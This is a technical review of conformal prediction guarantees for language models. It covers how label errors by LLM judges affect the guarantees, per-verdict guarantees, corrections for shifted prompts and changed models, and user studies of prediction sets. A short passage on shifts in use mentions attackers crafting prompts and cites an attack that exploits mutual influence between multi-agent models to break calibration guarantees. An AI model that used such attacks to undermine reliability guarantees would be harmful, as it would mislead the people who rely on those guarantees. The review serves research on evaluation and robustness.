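Language models are now commonly used as judges because they are cheap and can recognise a correct answer in different wordings. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to label claims about images, and one person who reviewed 372 of the claims agreed with 86% of the labels. This figure isn't enough to calculate the bound. The guarantee would still hold if all the disagreements were over true claims that GPT-5.4 had labelled false, but if they were all over false claims it had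 labelled true, about a quarter of the claims it labelled true would be false.

### Random errors and shared blind spots

Two groups tested the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the calibration labels at random and measuring the results against the original labels. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested a system that accepts or withholds a language model's verdicts on which of two responses is better. They counted an accepted verdict as an error if it disagreed with the human preference. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested a filter that removes doubtful claims from image descriptions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on the RewardBench benchmark and for LLaVA-1.5, an older image model, both with a nominal α of 10%.

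| Labels flipped | SCOPE: errors among accepted verdicts | SCOPE: verdicts accepted | IntroConformal: false share of claims | IntroConformal: responses left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.9% | 89.1% | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 66.8% | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.3% | 19.5% | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0% | 0% | under 0.1% | 77.1% |

Random errors made both systems more cautious. The reason is easiest to see with two numbers that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use in *Noisy but Valid* to describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good outputs that it flags. The failure rate according to the judge is then

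judged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × real rate.

Flipping 5% of labels at random gives a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. Good outputs greatly outnumber bad ones, so most of the flips turn a success into an apparent failure. To keep the judged error rate at 10%, the real error rate can be at most (0.10 − 0.05)/0.90, or 5.6%. With 5% of labels flipped, SCOPE's measured error rates were between 4.6% and 5.6% for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With 10% flipped, even perfect verdicts appear wrong 10% of the time, so the system can accept almost nothing.

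If a judge misses half of all errors and never rejects a good output (a TPR of 50% and an FPR of zero), a judged error rate of 10% means a real rate of 20%, and the calibration data would not show the difference. The system would also keep more text than it would with an accurate judge, so the bad judge could look like the better choice. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that systematic bias of this kind could make the threshold too permissive, but neither group's experiments include it.

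Label errors can also raise or lower coverage in classifiers. When Einbinder, Bates and colleagues calibrated on one annotator's image labels, coverage of the majority label rose from 90% to about 93%, and the sets grew. But in simulated data, coverage fell below the target when they relabelled examples of the rarest class as the most common one. They compare this to medical data in which annotators mistake rare abnormal cases for normal ones. They also prove that any kind of label error lowers coverage for at least one nonconformity score. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) gives general bounds that allow errors to move coverage in either direction.

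### How well language-model judges agree with people

The four open models tested in SCOPE, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, agreed with human preferences on 73% to 89% of comparisons from three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions about reasoning, maths and code, the two smallest models agreed with the benchmark's labels only 58% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) found in *Trust or Escalate* that GPT-4-turbo matched the majority of human annotators 72% to 76% of the time, about as often as a typical annotator did. But the model was badly overconfident, and on one dataset its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. All these models are now out of date, and the tests mostly concern preferences rather than factual correctness.

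Several findings suggest that a judge's errors are systematic. Badshah and colleagues list known biases towards responses in a particular position, longer responses and text that resembles the judge's own. They also sampled the same judge five times on each comparison and used agreement between the verdicts as a measure of confidence, though agreement can't expose a mistake that the judge repeats every time. In five of six tests, this measure was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

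Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) reports that calibrated panels of 38 to 174 judges gave better probabilities when they kept the weak judges, with the smallest gains when the judges were redundant. The size of the benefit is doubtful because the reported loss on JudgeBench implies that the panel typically gave the right response a probability of about 98%, which is hard to believe for such a difficult benchmark.

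In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models score 240 summaries from 1 to 5, then built a conformal set around each score to cover the average human score 90% of the time. For relevance, the sets contained about three of the five possible scores. For consistency with the source document, the criterion closest to factual correctness, they contained 4.5 to 5.0, so the judge's score ruled out almost none of the possible human scores.

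Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tended to have large sets for the same summaries, and interpret this as evidence that some documents are hard for every judge. But their method uses one threshold for all summaries, so a set's size depends only on the judge's score. With a threshold of 2, a score of 5 gives a set of three scores and a score of 3 gives all five. The finding therefore shows that judges give similar scores, which is much weaker evidence of shared errors.

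Shared errors are a particular concern when related models write, judge and label the answers. In some of the tests in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, one Qwen model answered the questions, a second judged the answers and a third supplied the labels used to calibrate the judge. The third model compared the answers with reference answers, which limits the problem. Without a reference, if all three models shared an error, the wrong answer would be judged and labeled correct.

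### Estimating a judge's error rates

A user who knows how often the judge passes wrong outputs can subtract that rate from α. If the judge's missed errors affect at most 3% of outputs, calibrating at 7% keeps the real failure rate within 10%. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues give an equivalent correction for label errors of a known size, though their printed formula mistakenly adds the size to α instead of subtracting it. If missed errors affect 10% of outputs or more, this method can't guarantee a failure rate within 10%. Changing the threshold also changes which errors remain, so the user should check the rate of missed errors again at the new setting.

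Feng, Shen and colleagues estimate a judge's TPR and FPR from a small set of human labels, then use its verdicts on a much larger set to test whether a model's real failure rate is below α. Suppose the TPR is 90%, the FPR is 5% and α is 10%. If a model fails exactly 10% of the time, the judge would mark 5% + 85% × 10% = 13.5% of its outputs as failures. If the user knew the TPR and FPR exactly and had 10,000 judged outputs, the judge would have to mark fewer than 12.9% of them as failures for the model to pass at 95% confidence, which corresponds to a real failure rate of 9.3%.

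In practice, the user has to estimate both rates. With 200 human labels, 20 of them failures, the cutoff falls to 10.8%, which corresponds to a real rate of 6.8%. A test that used only the 200 human labels would have a cutoff of about 6.5%, so the 10,000 verdicts add very little. If the judge were slightly worse, with an FPR of 10%, and the real failure rate were close to 10%, the user would do better to use the human labels alone.

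Feng, Shen and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chatbot responses. It kept the rate of wrongly approving a bad model near its 5% limit. Prediction-powered methods, which correct the judge's average without modelling its two error rates, were usually better at approving good models. But modelling the rates shows a user what is wrong with the judge. The proof uses a normal approximation, so the 5% limit is only approximate when there are few human labels or failures, although the paper describes its guarantee as valid for finite samples.

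These corrections also assume that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets of data. Human labels for one model's outputs may therefore be useless for another model's. In Liu, Qiao and colleagues' tests, the stricter database check passed too many queries from one model and too few from another.

Some corrections need an even stronger assumption. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) uses only noisy labels to recover the threshold that error-free labels would give, provided the user knows the noise rate. It assumes that label errors don't depend on the input once the true label is fixed. A language-model judge probably breaks this assumption by missing more errors on obscure subjects. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead models the gap between human and machine ratings using chosen features of the examples, and tests which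 features matter.

### Guarantees for individual verdicts

Another way to limit judge errors is to accept only the verdicts that are likely to be right. Jung and colleagues guarantee that

P(the judge agrees with the human majority | the judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1−α

for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. They estimate confidence by prompting the model several times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the results. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a calibrated threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest is also unsure, the system abstains.

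The test used pairs of summaries, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo as judges and 500 human-labelled pairs for calibration. At a target of 90% agreement and δ = 10%, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of pairs. The two weaker models supplied more than half of the verdicts. GPT-4-turbo never reached 90% agreement when it had to judge every pair.

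SCOPE uses a single judge and presents each pair in both orders to reduce the effect of position. SCOPE looks for the largest group of low-uncertainty calibration verdicts in which the number of errors is at most one less than α times the size of the group. At α = 10%, a group of 100 verdicts may contain up to nine errors. On the three main benchmarks, measured error rates were 9.7% to 9.9%, and the system accepted between 25% and 98% of verdicts.

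However, SCOPE's theorem does not hold in general. Suppose a judge is wrong 12% of the time and its uncertainty scores are random. Every threshold has an error rate of 12%, so SCOPE should accept no verdicts at α = 10%. But it accepts some whenever the ten calibration verdicts with the lowest uncertainty are all correct, which happens 28% of the time. The proof treats the new comparison as interchangeable with the calibration ones, even though only the calibration ones helped to choose the threshold. SCOPE's good results therefore depend on having an informative uncertainty score and plenty of data.

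*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies a similar idea to the correctness of answers, and lets an uncertain judge search the web before deciding whether to abstain. When Qwen3-8B judged answers to Natural Questions from another copy of itself with a 20% error target, it gave a verdict on 7% of them from memory and 82% with web search. But with a 5% target, none of the four judges gave a verdict on more than 1% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers to the same questions. The proof assumes that the pair of thresholds is fixed in advance, but the main results come from searching over many pairs on the calibration data. The researchers also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search.

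A user who labels a calibration set this way needs people to label the prompts on which the judge abstains. Those prompts are probably harder, so if they were left out, the rest would no longer be exchangeable with the prompts met in use. If correctness labels behaved like the comparisons of summaries, people would label 443 of 1,000 prompts, and up to 10% of the model's other 557 labels could be wrong. That is up to 5.6% of the calibration set, more than half of a 10% error level. If half of those errors were wrong answers labeled correct, they would raise the failure rate by up to 2.8 percentage points.

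### Questions with no agreed answer

The bound on judge errors assumes that an output is either right or wrong. People who know all the facts may still disagree about whether a novel is its author's best, and an answer to such a question has no correct label against which to measure the judge's errors.

Researchers usually settle such cases by convention. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as true, so their guarantee doesn't limit contestable opinions. Jung and colleagues use the majority preference, which treats a vote of three to two the same as a unanimous one. They report that their system tends to abstain on comparisons people find subjective. SCOPE leaves out ties, so its results apply only to pairs where people expressed a preference. These choices affect the measured error rate, as they did for the database questions that experts found too vague to judge.

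Feng, Shen and colleagues suggest treating the truth as an unobserved variable that human labels only partly reveal. A simpler option is to make the disagreement part of the loss. If two of five annotators object to something in a response, its loss is 0.4. Deleting claims can't create new objections of this kind, so conformal risk control applies, and its guarantee becomes

P(a randomly chosen annotator objects to the filtered response) ≤ α.

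One randomly chosen annotator per prompt is enough for this guarantee, because each prompt and its annotator together form one exchangeable example. More annotators per prompt make the threshold less variable but cost more. The filter will delete many opinions that people disagree about, since even a view that 80% of annotators accept has a loss of 0.2.

The guarantee also applies only to the judgments of people like the annotators. If crowd workers label medical advice, a 10% limit on how often they object doesn't limit how often a doctor would.

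## Stress tests with shifted prompts and changed models

Even perfect labels describe only the prompts and model used for calibration, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions or the provider changes the model. Coverage may fall only slightly, depending on how much has changed.

### How far coverage can fall

Total variation distance measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the calibration examples come from one distribution and the new example from another,

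coverage ≥ 1 − α − (total variation distance between the two).

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) give a short proof of the bound in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. Once the calibration set has fixed the threshold, success on the new prompt is an event, so its probabilities under the two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance. Averaging over calibration sets gives the bound. *C-GRPO* (2026) proves a similar bound by coupling, which pairs draws from the two distributions so that they match as often as possible. The paired draws differ with probability equal to the total variation distance, and coverage can change only when they differ.

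Suppose 80% of test prompts are familiar and get 90% coverage, while 20% are of a new kind and get 50%. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%. If the new kind never appeared in calibration, the total variation distance between calibration and test prompts is 0.2, and the bound guarantees only 70%. Coverage would fall that far only if no prompts of the new kind were covered and they had replaced only prompts that used to be covered.

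Nobody can calculate this distance for real text, and C-RAG's bound for shifted prompts has the same problem. The distance can also greatly overstate the loss of coverage. Rewording every prompt could bring it close to 1, but *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* points out that a shift affects coverage only through the distribution of scores. If correct answers score the same as before, coverage doesn't change. Checking this requires labels for the new prompts, and a user who has those labels can measure coverage directly.

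### Shifts that happen in use

Several kinds of change can occur after calibration:

- Users ask about new topics. In Kumar and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, a change of subject lowered coverage to 83%.
- Users phrase the same questions differently, for example by speaking instead of typing.
- The provider updates the model or changes its settings.
- Users adapt to the system, perhaps by rewording questions whose answers keep losing half their claims.
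- Attackers write prompts to make the system fail.
- Prompts depend on one another, as in a conversation where each question follows from the last answer.

Attackers can do the most damage, because a system with 90% coverage still fails on some prompts, and an attacker who finds one can send it repeatedly. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack on systems in which several language models see one another's answers. The attacker uses the models' influence on one another to break a guarantee that depends on clean calibration data.

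Mahrous and Di Pietro study what happens when people adapt to a system and its owner keeps retraining it until it stabilises. Changing the predictor by an amount d moves the data distribution by at most L × d, where L measures how strongly people react. If L is below 1, coverage at the stable point is achievable but needs about 1/(1−L)² times as much data, which is 4 times at L = 0.5 and 100 times at L = 0.9. If L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee coverage in every such situation without returning every possible answer in some of them. Their examples concern loans and similar decisions, and they didn't test language models.

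Dependence within a conversation is easier to handle, because separate conversations may still be exchangeable. The user can calibrate on whole conversations and count one as a failure if any turn contains an error. But 1,000 labelled turns might then provide only 100 calibration examples. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), in which several models debate a question in rounds, has a related problem. Its guarantee holds for any single round chosen in advance, so stopping whenever the answer looks settled would need a further correction.

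### The same model with different settings

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the model and the questions fixed and varied only the temperature and the quantisation, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Three levels of precision and four temperatures made 12 configurations. They tested eight small models on tasks with fixed answer lists, using one minus the answer's probability as the score.

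In the earlier multiple-choice example, the four options had probabilities of 62%, 28%, 8% and 2% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the same logits give 82%, 17%, 1.5% and 0.1%. A threshold of 0.80 keeps options with a probability of at least 20%, so the set contains two options at the first temperature but only one at the second. If the second option is correct, lowering the temperature removes the correct answer from the set.

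The table shows average coverage over the eight models at a 90% target. The models always ran at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5, and only the calibration settings changed.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

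Some of these mismatches are large, such as calibrating at a temperature of 2.0 and running at 0.5. But coverage also varied unpredictably between models. On DBpedia-14, with the precision fixed and results averaged over the temperatures in use, coverage under the worst calibration setting was 22% for one model and 89% for another.

Calibrating on a mixture of all 12 configurations didn't solve the problem, as coverage on MMLU-Pro was still only 68.6%. Calibrating each configuration separately and using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases but produced larger sets. This method protects only against the configurations that the user tested. A similar problem is likely for open text when scores depend on repeated samples.

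### Claim filtering with unfamiliar and false claims

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (March 2026), Chen and colleagues tested claim filtering on biographies, MATH problems and Natural Questions. They gave the model a reference text with each prompt, so the results don't depend on a search engine finding the right document. The text was the person's Wikipedia page for biographies, a long annotated answer for Natural Questions, and a summary of the knowledge needed, written by GPT-5 nano, for MATH problems.

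GPT-5 nano also split the responses into claims and labelled them. On 200 biography claims, its labels matched one graduate student's 76.5% of the time and another's 77% of the time. The students agreed with each other on 73% of the claims, so the measured error rates are uncertain.

Chen and colleagues added four measures of usefulness because an empty response counts as correct. Suppose a filter empties 40 of 100 responses, and 54 of the remaining 60 contain nothing false. Suppose also that 75 responses had enough correct information to answer the question before filtering, and 45 still do afterward.

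| Measure | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| Ordinary correctness, counting empty responses | 94% |
| Non-empty rate | 60% |
| Correctness among non-empty responses | 90% |
| Responses sufficient to answer the question | 45% |
| Share of originally sufficient responses that remain sufficient | 60% |

At strict targets, every scoring method kept few of the true claims. The last measure was usually higher than the one above it, especially on mathematics and search questions, so some of the information was already missing from the original responses.

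To test a change of model, the researchers calibrated on Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 examples, whose claims came from GPT-4, and then filtered responses from small open models. Correctness often fell below the target, especially on MATH. Some scores based on textual entailment met the target with Qwen3-4B but kept far fewer true claims, and those scores missed the target with Llama-3.2-3B. Calibrating on the responses of the model in use to 50 prompts avoided most of these failures.

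This comparison changes the labeller as well as the model. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled the test claims. If GPT-5 nano is stricter, that would also raise the measured error rate. With only 50 calibration prompts, a shortfall of a few points could be chance.

Chen and colleagues also replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with plausible false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the false claims and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. Correctness dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose, with a quick drop on MATH even at 10%. Stricter targets could raise correctness again, but they also removed many more true claims.

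A few false claims do so much damage because only one has to pass the filter to leave an error in the response. Suppose a response has 20 true claims, some of which are replaced with false ones, and each false claim has a 20% chance of passing the filter, independently of the others. If 10% of the claims are replaced, the response contains two false claims, and the chance that at least one passes is 36%. That chance rises to 67% with five false claims and 89% with ten.

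The researchers then also added false claims to the calibration data, while keeping the test share at 25%. Calibrating with 10% left correctness well below the target. Calibrating with 25% restored it, because the two sets were exchangeable again, and 50% made the filter too strict. Even at 25%, many more responses came out empty than when neither set had injected claims. A real user also wouldn't know what share to add or what the false claims would look like.

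A better score would reduce this problem, but larger models didn't reliably produce one. As a scorer, Qwen3-0.6B did about as well as the 32-billion-parameter version. It helped to give the scorer the reference text, to ask for numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and to average several responses. Chain-of-thought reasoning didn't help consistently.

Small entailment models, which estimate whether a text supports a claim, matched or beat language-model scorers on biographies, but the language models kept more true claims on MATH. Chen and colleagues say that the language models need more than 100 times as much compute as the entailment models. By their own figures, however, a single call to gpt-oss-20b needs about 29 times as much, and a call to Qwen3-8B about 67 times. Averaging five responses per claim, as they did in several tests, would raise the figure for gpt-oss-20b to about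 150 times.

### Weighting the calibration examples

If the mix of prompts has changed, the user can give more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani and co-workers introduced this correction in 2019. The weight is the density ratio,

r(x) = (how common x is among new prompts) / (how common x is in calibration).

The threshold is the lowest score such that the calibration scores at or below it carry at least 1−α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new prompt, whose score is treated as infinite.

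Suppose the calibration set has 80 general questions and 20 medical ones, but half of the new prompts are medical. Each general question gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each medical question gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. For a new medical question, the total weight, including its own, is 80 × 0.625 + 20 × 2.5 + 2.5 = 102.5. At α = 10%, the weights of the scores up to the threshold must therefore add up to at least 92.25.

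If the 20 highest calibration scores all belong to medical questions, the weighted threshold is the fourth highest score, and the three above it have a total weight of 7.5. The ordinary threshold would be the tenth highest, with nine of the 20 medical scores above it. On the new mix, the ordinary threshold would give about 78% coverage and the weighted one about 93%.

The correction assumes that the mix of prompts has changed but the correct answers to a given prompt have not. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses that it also requires the density ratio to be known or well estimated. It can't help with a topic that never appeared in calibration, because there are no examples to give more weight to. Unequal weights also reduce the effective sample size. By a standard measure, (Σr)²/Σr², it is 64 for the 100 prompts in this example.

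The user can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to distinguish new prompts from calibration ones. With equal numbers of each, a prompt that the classifier rates as 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. This estimate is unreliable for raw text because prompts can differ in so many ways.

*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the classifier on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. It also replaces the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one very unusual prompt can't make the method return every answer. All the new prompts then share one threshold. If a few calibration prompts carry most of the weight, the replacement weight can still exceed a share α of the total, in which case every answer qualifies.

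One experiment covered 16 older open models and 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary calibration, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs. The weighted method gave every model higher median coverage and far fewer cases of low coverage, with modestly larger prediction sets. The gains were largest where ordinary coverage was lowest, but a higher threshold for every pair would produce some of the same pattern, because coverage near 100% has little room to rise.

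The method has no exact guarantee. Its coverage bound subtracts a weighted average of the total variation distances between the calibration and new scores, and the user can't measure those distances. The method also needs a batch of unlabelled new prompts. The tests used only multiple-choice questions.

If prompts change gradually, the user can instead give more weight to recent ones. Barber and colleagues prove that fixed weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 reduce coverage by at most

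Σ wᵢ · dᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of examples and the same sequence with example i and the new one swapped. For independent examples, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of those two examples.

Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts and the distribution shifts by a distance of 0.0001 with each one. With equal weights, coverage could fall by up to ten percentage points. Giving each prompt 99% of the weight of the next one lowers that limit to about two points, but it also reduces the effective sample size to about 200. Unlike density-ratio weights, these decaying weights can't adapt to the new prompt, but they keep the full coverage guarantee if the distribution hasn't changed.

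### Unknown mixtures of known groups

Setting a separate threshold for each topic also protects coverage when the mix of topics changes. If every topic has 90% coverage, so does any mix of them. But the system has to identify the topic of each new prompt.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use a classifier that gives a probability for each group. Suppose there are 99 calibration prompts in each of two groups, and a new prompt is 70% likely to be medical and 30% likely to be general. The method chooses the lowest threshold q for which

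0.7 × (medical scores up to q)/100 + 0.3 × (general scores up to q)/100 ≥ 0.9.

A threshold that includes 87 medical scores and 98 general ones qualifies, since 0.609 + 0.294 = 0.903.

The proof requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate on average at each value it outputs, within every mixture of groups that might occur. A batch version averages the probabilities over all the new prompts and requires only that average to be accurate. Both versions assume that the new prompts come from the known groups.

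The researchers also tested a version that needs no group labels but has no proof of coverage. It keeps the calibration examples most similar to the new prompt and weights them by similarity. They used it to flag wrong answers from Llama-3-8B on 100 different mixtures of TriviaQA and GSM8K questions. Across mixtures, the share of wrong answers flagged stayed much closer to the target than with ordinary calibration, which met the target on average but varied widely. Trivia and arithmetic questions are easy to tell apart, so overlapping topics would be a harder test.

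### Declining unfamiliar prompts

Instead of adjusting the threshold, a system can decline prompts that look unlike the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a p-value based on the model's uncertainty:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as uncertain) / (n+1).

If only two of 99 calibration prompts have uncertainty at least as high as the new prompt's, the p-value is 3/100, and a system with a 5% cutoff declines to answer.

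In one test, Llama-3.1-8B answered MMLU-Pro questions using a threshold calibrated on psychology questions, with a 28% error target. The sets missed the correct answer on 83% of maths questions. Screening reduced the error rate to 15%, but the main results don't give the share of maths questions the system declined, so it is hard to judge how useful it remained. A stricter version counts only calibration questions whose sets contained the correct answer. When calibrated on psychology or biology, this version produced sets that contained exactly one answer and mostly had no errors, which suggests that only easy questions remained.

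An unfamiliar prompt can still get a high p-value. If the model confidently gives wrong answers on a new topic, its uncertainty is low and the prompts pass the test. Screening also makes the accepted prompts a selected group, so the original guarantee doesn't automatically apply to them.

### Updating the threshold with feedback

If someone checks each response after the system has produced it, the system can use adaptive conformal inference, the method from CAS's training, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021. After response t, it changes the working error level to

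αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.01, a failure lowers the level by 0.9 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.1, so one failure cancels nine successes.

This limits the long-run failure rate without any assumption about the prompts, provided the system has an output that never counts as a failure. A claim filter can return an empty response whenever the level reaches zero, so the level can't fall far below zero. If the level starts at 10%, the number of failures can exceed the target by at most 11, however long the system runs. After 1,000 responses, the failure rate is at most 11.1%.

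The guarantee covers only the average over time. A system could meet it by failing on several important questions in a row and then returning empty responses until the average recovered. Feedback is the larger practical problem, since someone has to judge whether each response was correct. User complaints are a poor substitute because users don't notice every false claim. Labelling only a random sample takes less work, but the threshold then reacts more slowly. *From Debate to Decision* suggests online methods for changing environments but doesn't use them.

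### Which shifts the corrections can handle

Each correction needs some information about the new prompts or outputs, so the best choice depends on what has changed and what the user can observe.

| Shift | What can help | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| New mix of familiar topics | Density-ratio weights, a group classifier or a threshold per topic | Labelled examples of every topic |
| New phrasing | Weights based on embeddings | Similar scores for prompts with similar meanings |
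| New model or settings | Recalibration | Labels for the new outputs |
| Gradual drift | More weight on recent examples, or online updating | A steady supply of labels |
| Users adapting | Repeated recalibration or online updating | New labels, and reactions that die down if the user recalibrates |
| Dependent turns | Calibration on whole conversations | Many separate conversations |
| Attacks | Online updating, for the long-run average only | Prompt and reliable feedback |

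No correction can guarantee useful answers to the first prompts on an entirely new topic, such as a product launched after calibration. As with very rare kinds of prompt, the labelled data would be the same whether the model's answers to these prompts were right or wrong, so the system can control its error rate only by withholding answers or deleting claims. The same limit applies when a fact changes but the prompts and the model's answers stay the same.

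The language-model studies discussed here all used benchmarks or simulated shifts. None measured coverage on a deployed system as its users' prompts changed, so there is no direct evidence about how quickly coverage falls in practice or whether these corrections would restore it.

A company could find out whether coverage has fallen by having experts check a random sample of its live responses. With 300 checks a month, it would almost certainly detect a fall from 90% to 82%. At the 33.8 minutes per response assumed for the health insurer, the checks would take about 170 hours a month.

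## Experiments on people who are shown prediction sets

A prediction set that contains the right answer is useful only if its reader can pick that answer out. Coverage doesn't measure this, so researchers have given prediction sets to people and counted how often they chose correctly. The main experiments all used fixed labels, such as the name of an object in a photograph.

### Conformal sets compared with lists of three

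Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people, each of whom did one of three tasks:

- ObjectNet: name an everyday object from a photograph taken at an awkward angle and shown for 0.22 seconds (20 options).
- GoEmotions: choose the emotion that a Reddit comment expresses (10 options).
- Few-NERD: say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as a politician or a sports team (20 options).

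For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any option. After 20 practice questions, they answered 50 or 100 test questions, with a bonus for accuracy.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers matched the coverage by measuring how often the lists of three missed the right answer on the calibration data and using that rate as α for the conformal sets. Participants saw the coverage on the screen but not the model's probabilities. In the table, the effect size is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between people. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

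| Task | Stated coverage | Average conformal set | Effect size, sets against lists of three | Effect size, sets against no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 94% | 1.7 options | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GoEmotions | 92% | 2.5 options | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Few-NERD | 98% | 1.8 options | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All six differences were statistically significant. On GoEmotions, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with lists of three, a gain of about two correct answers in 50. People with conformal sets were also significantly faster than both other groups on Few-NERD. Speed did not differ significantly on the other two tasks, though on GoEmotions the people without help were fastest.

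Conformal sets were smaller on average than the lists, and their size also varied with the difficulty of the question. The trial can't separate the effects of these two advantages. People gained most when the set contained a single option. A more efficient score can help people as well as shrink the sets. In a follow-up with 50 more people, a less efficient score raised the average GoEmotions set from 2.5 options to 2.8 at the same target coverage, and accuracy fell to 56.9%.

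On two of the three tasks, accepting the model's top answer would have worked better than asking a person to choose from a set. That answer was right 67.2% of the time on GoEmotions, eight points more often than people with conformal sets, and 91.1% of the time on Few-NERD, more often than any group of people. People did better than it only on ObjectNet, where the model's accuracy was 83.3%. No group in this trial saw just one answer, so the trial doesn't show how people would have used one.

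### Sets compared with one answer and with stated probabilities

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) did compare conformal sets with a single answer. They divided 600 people equally among four conditions: no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set with a 95% target. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's probabilities, but the sets did not. Each person labelled 16 images, using a search tool to choose from 1,000 labels. Four images resembled the calibration data. The researchers had corrupted the other twelve with heavy blur, snow or frost, which breaks exchangeability.

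Overall, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with the top ten answers and 66% with a prediction set. The 3-point gap between the set and the top answer is about half an image out of 16. The gap depends on the mix of images, because the best display changed with how hard the images were.

| Images | Average set size | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
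| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted images, every display included the right label, so people shown prediction sets did worse only because they found that label harder to pick out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stated probabilities made the choice easier. The two kinds of display also differed in length, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities.

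On the hard corrupted images, the sets grew large enough to contain the right label 90% of the time, while the top ten contained it 60% of the time in one group of images and 20% in the other. But people shown sets were right only about half the time. For the images with the largest sets, people without any help did just as well (52.2%), and those who saw the top answer or the top ten did worse, so an unreliable suggestion can be worse than none. The 90% figure is somewhat favourable to sets, because coverage on other samples of corrupted images was closer to 80%.

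People did not seem to notice which display helped them most. When the researchers asked how much they would pay to use their display again, the average was $1.78 for sets, $1.84 for the top ten and $1.70 for the top answer, all more than the $0.86 to $0.98 that the displays had added to earnings. An earlier experiment by Babbar and co-workers found that people trusted conformal sets more than single answers, but with 15 people per group it was too small to compare accuracy.

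### Making people choose from the set

In both trials, people could ignore the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested what happens when they can't. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. In the strict version, people had to choose from the set. In the lenient version, they could also click "Other" and choose any category. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the model alone was right 84.8% of the time.

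The strict version, which required people to choose an answer from the set, gave higher accuracy at every competitive error level. People who could choose outside the set sometimes answered correctly when it lacked the right answer, but more often they answered incorrectly even though the set contained it.

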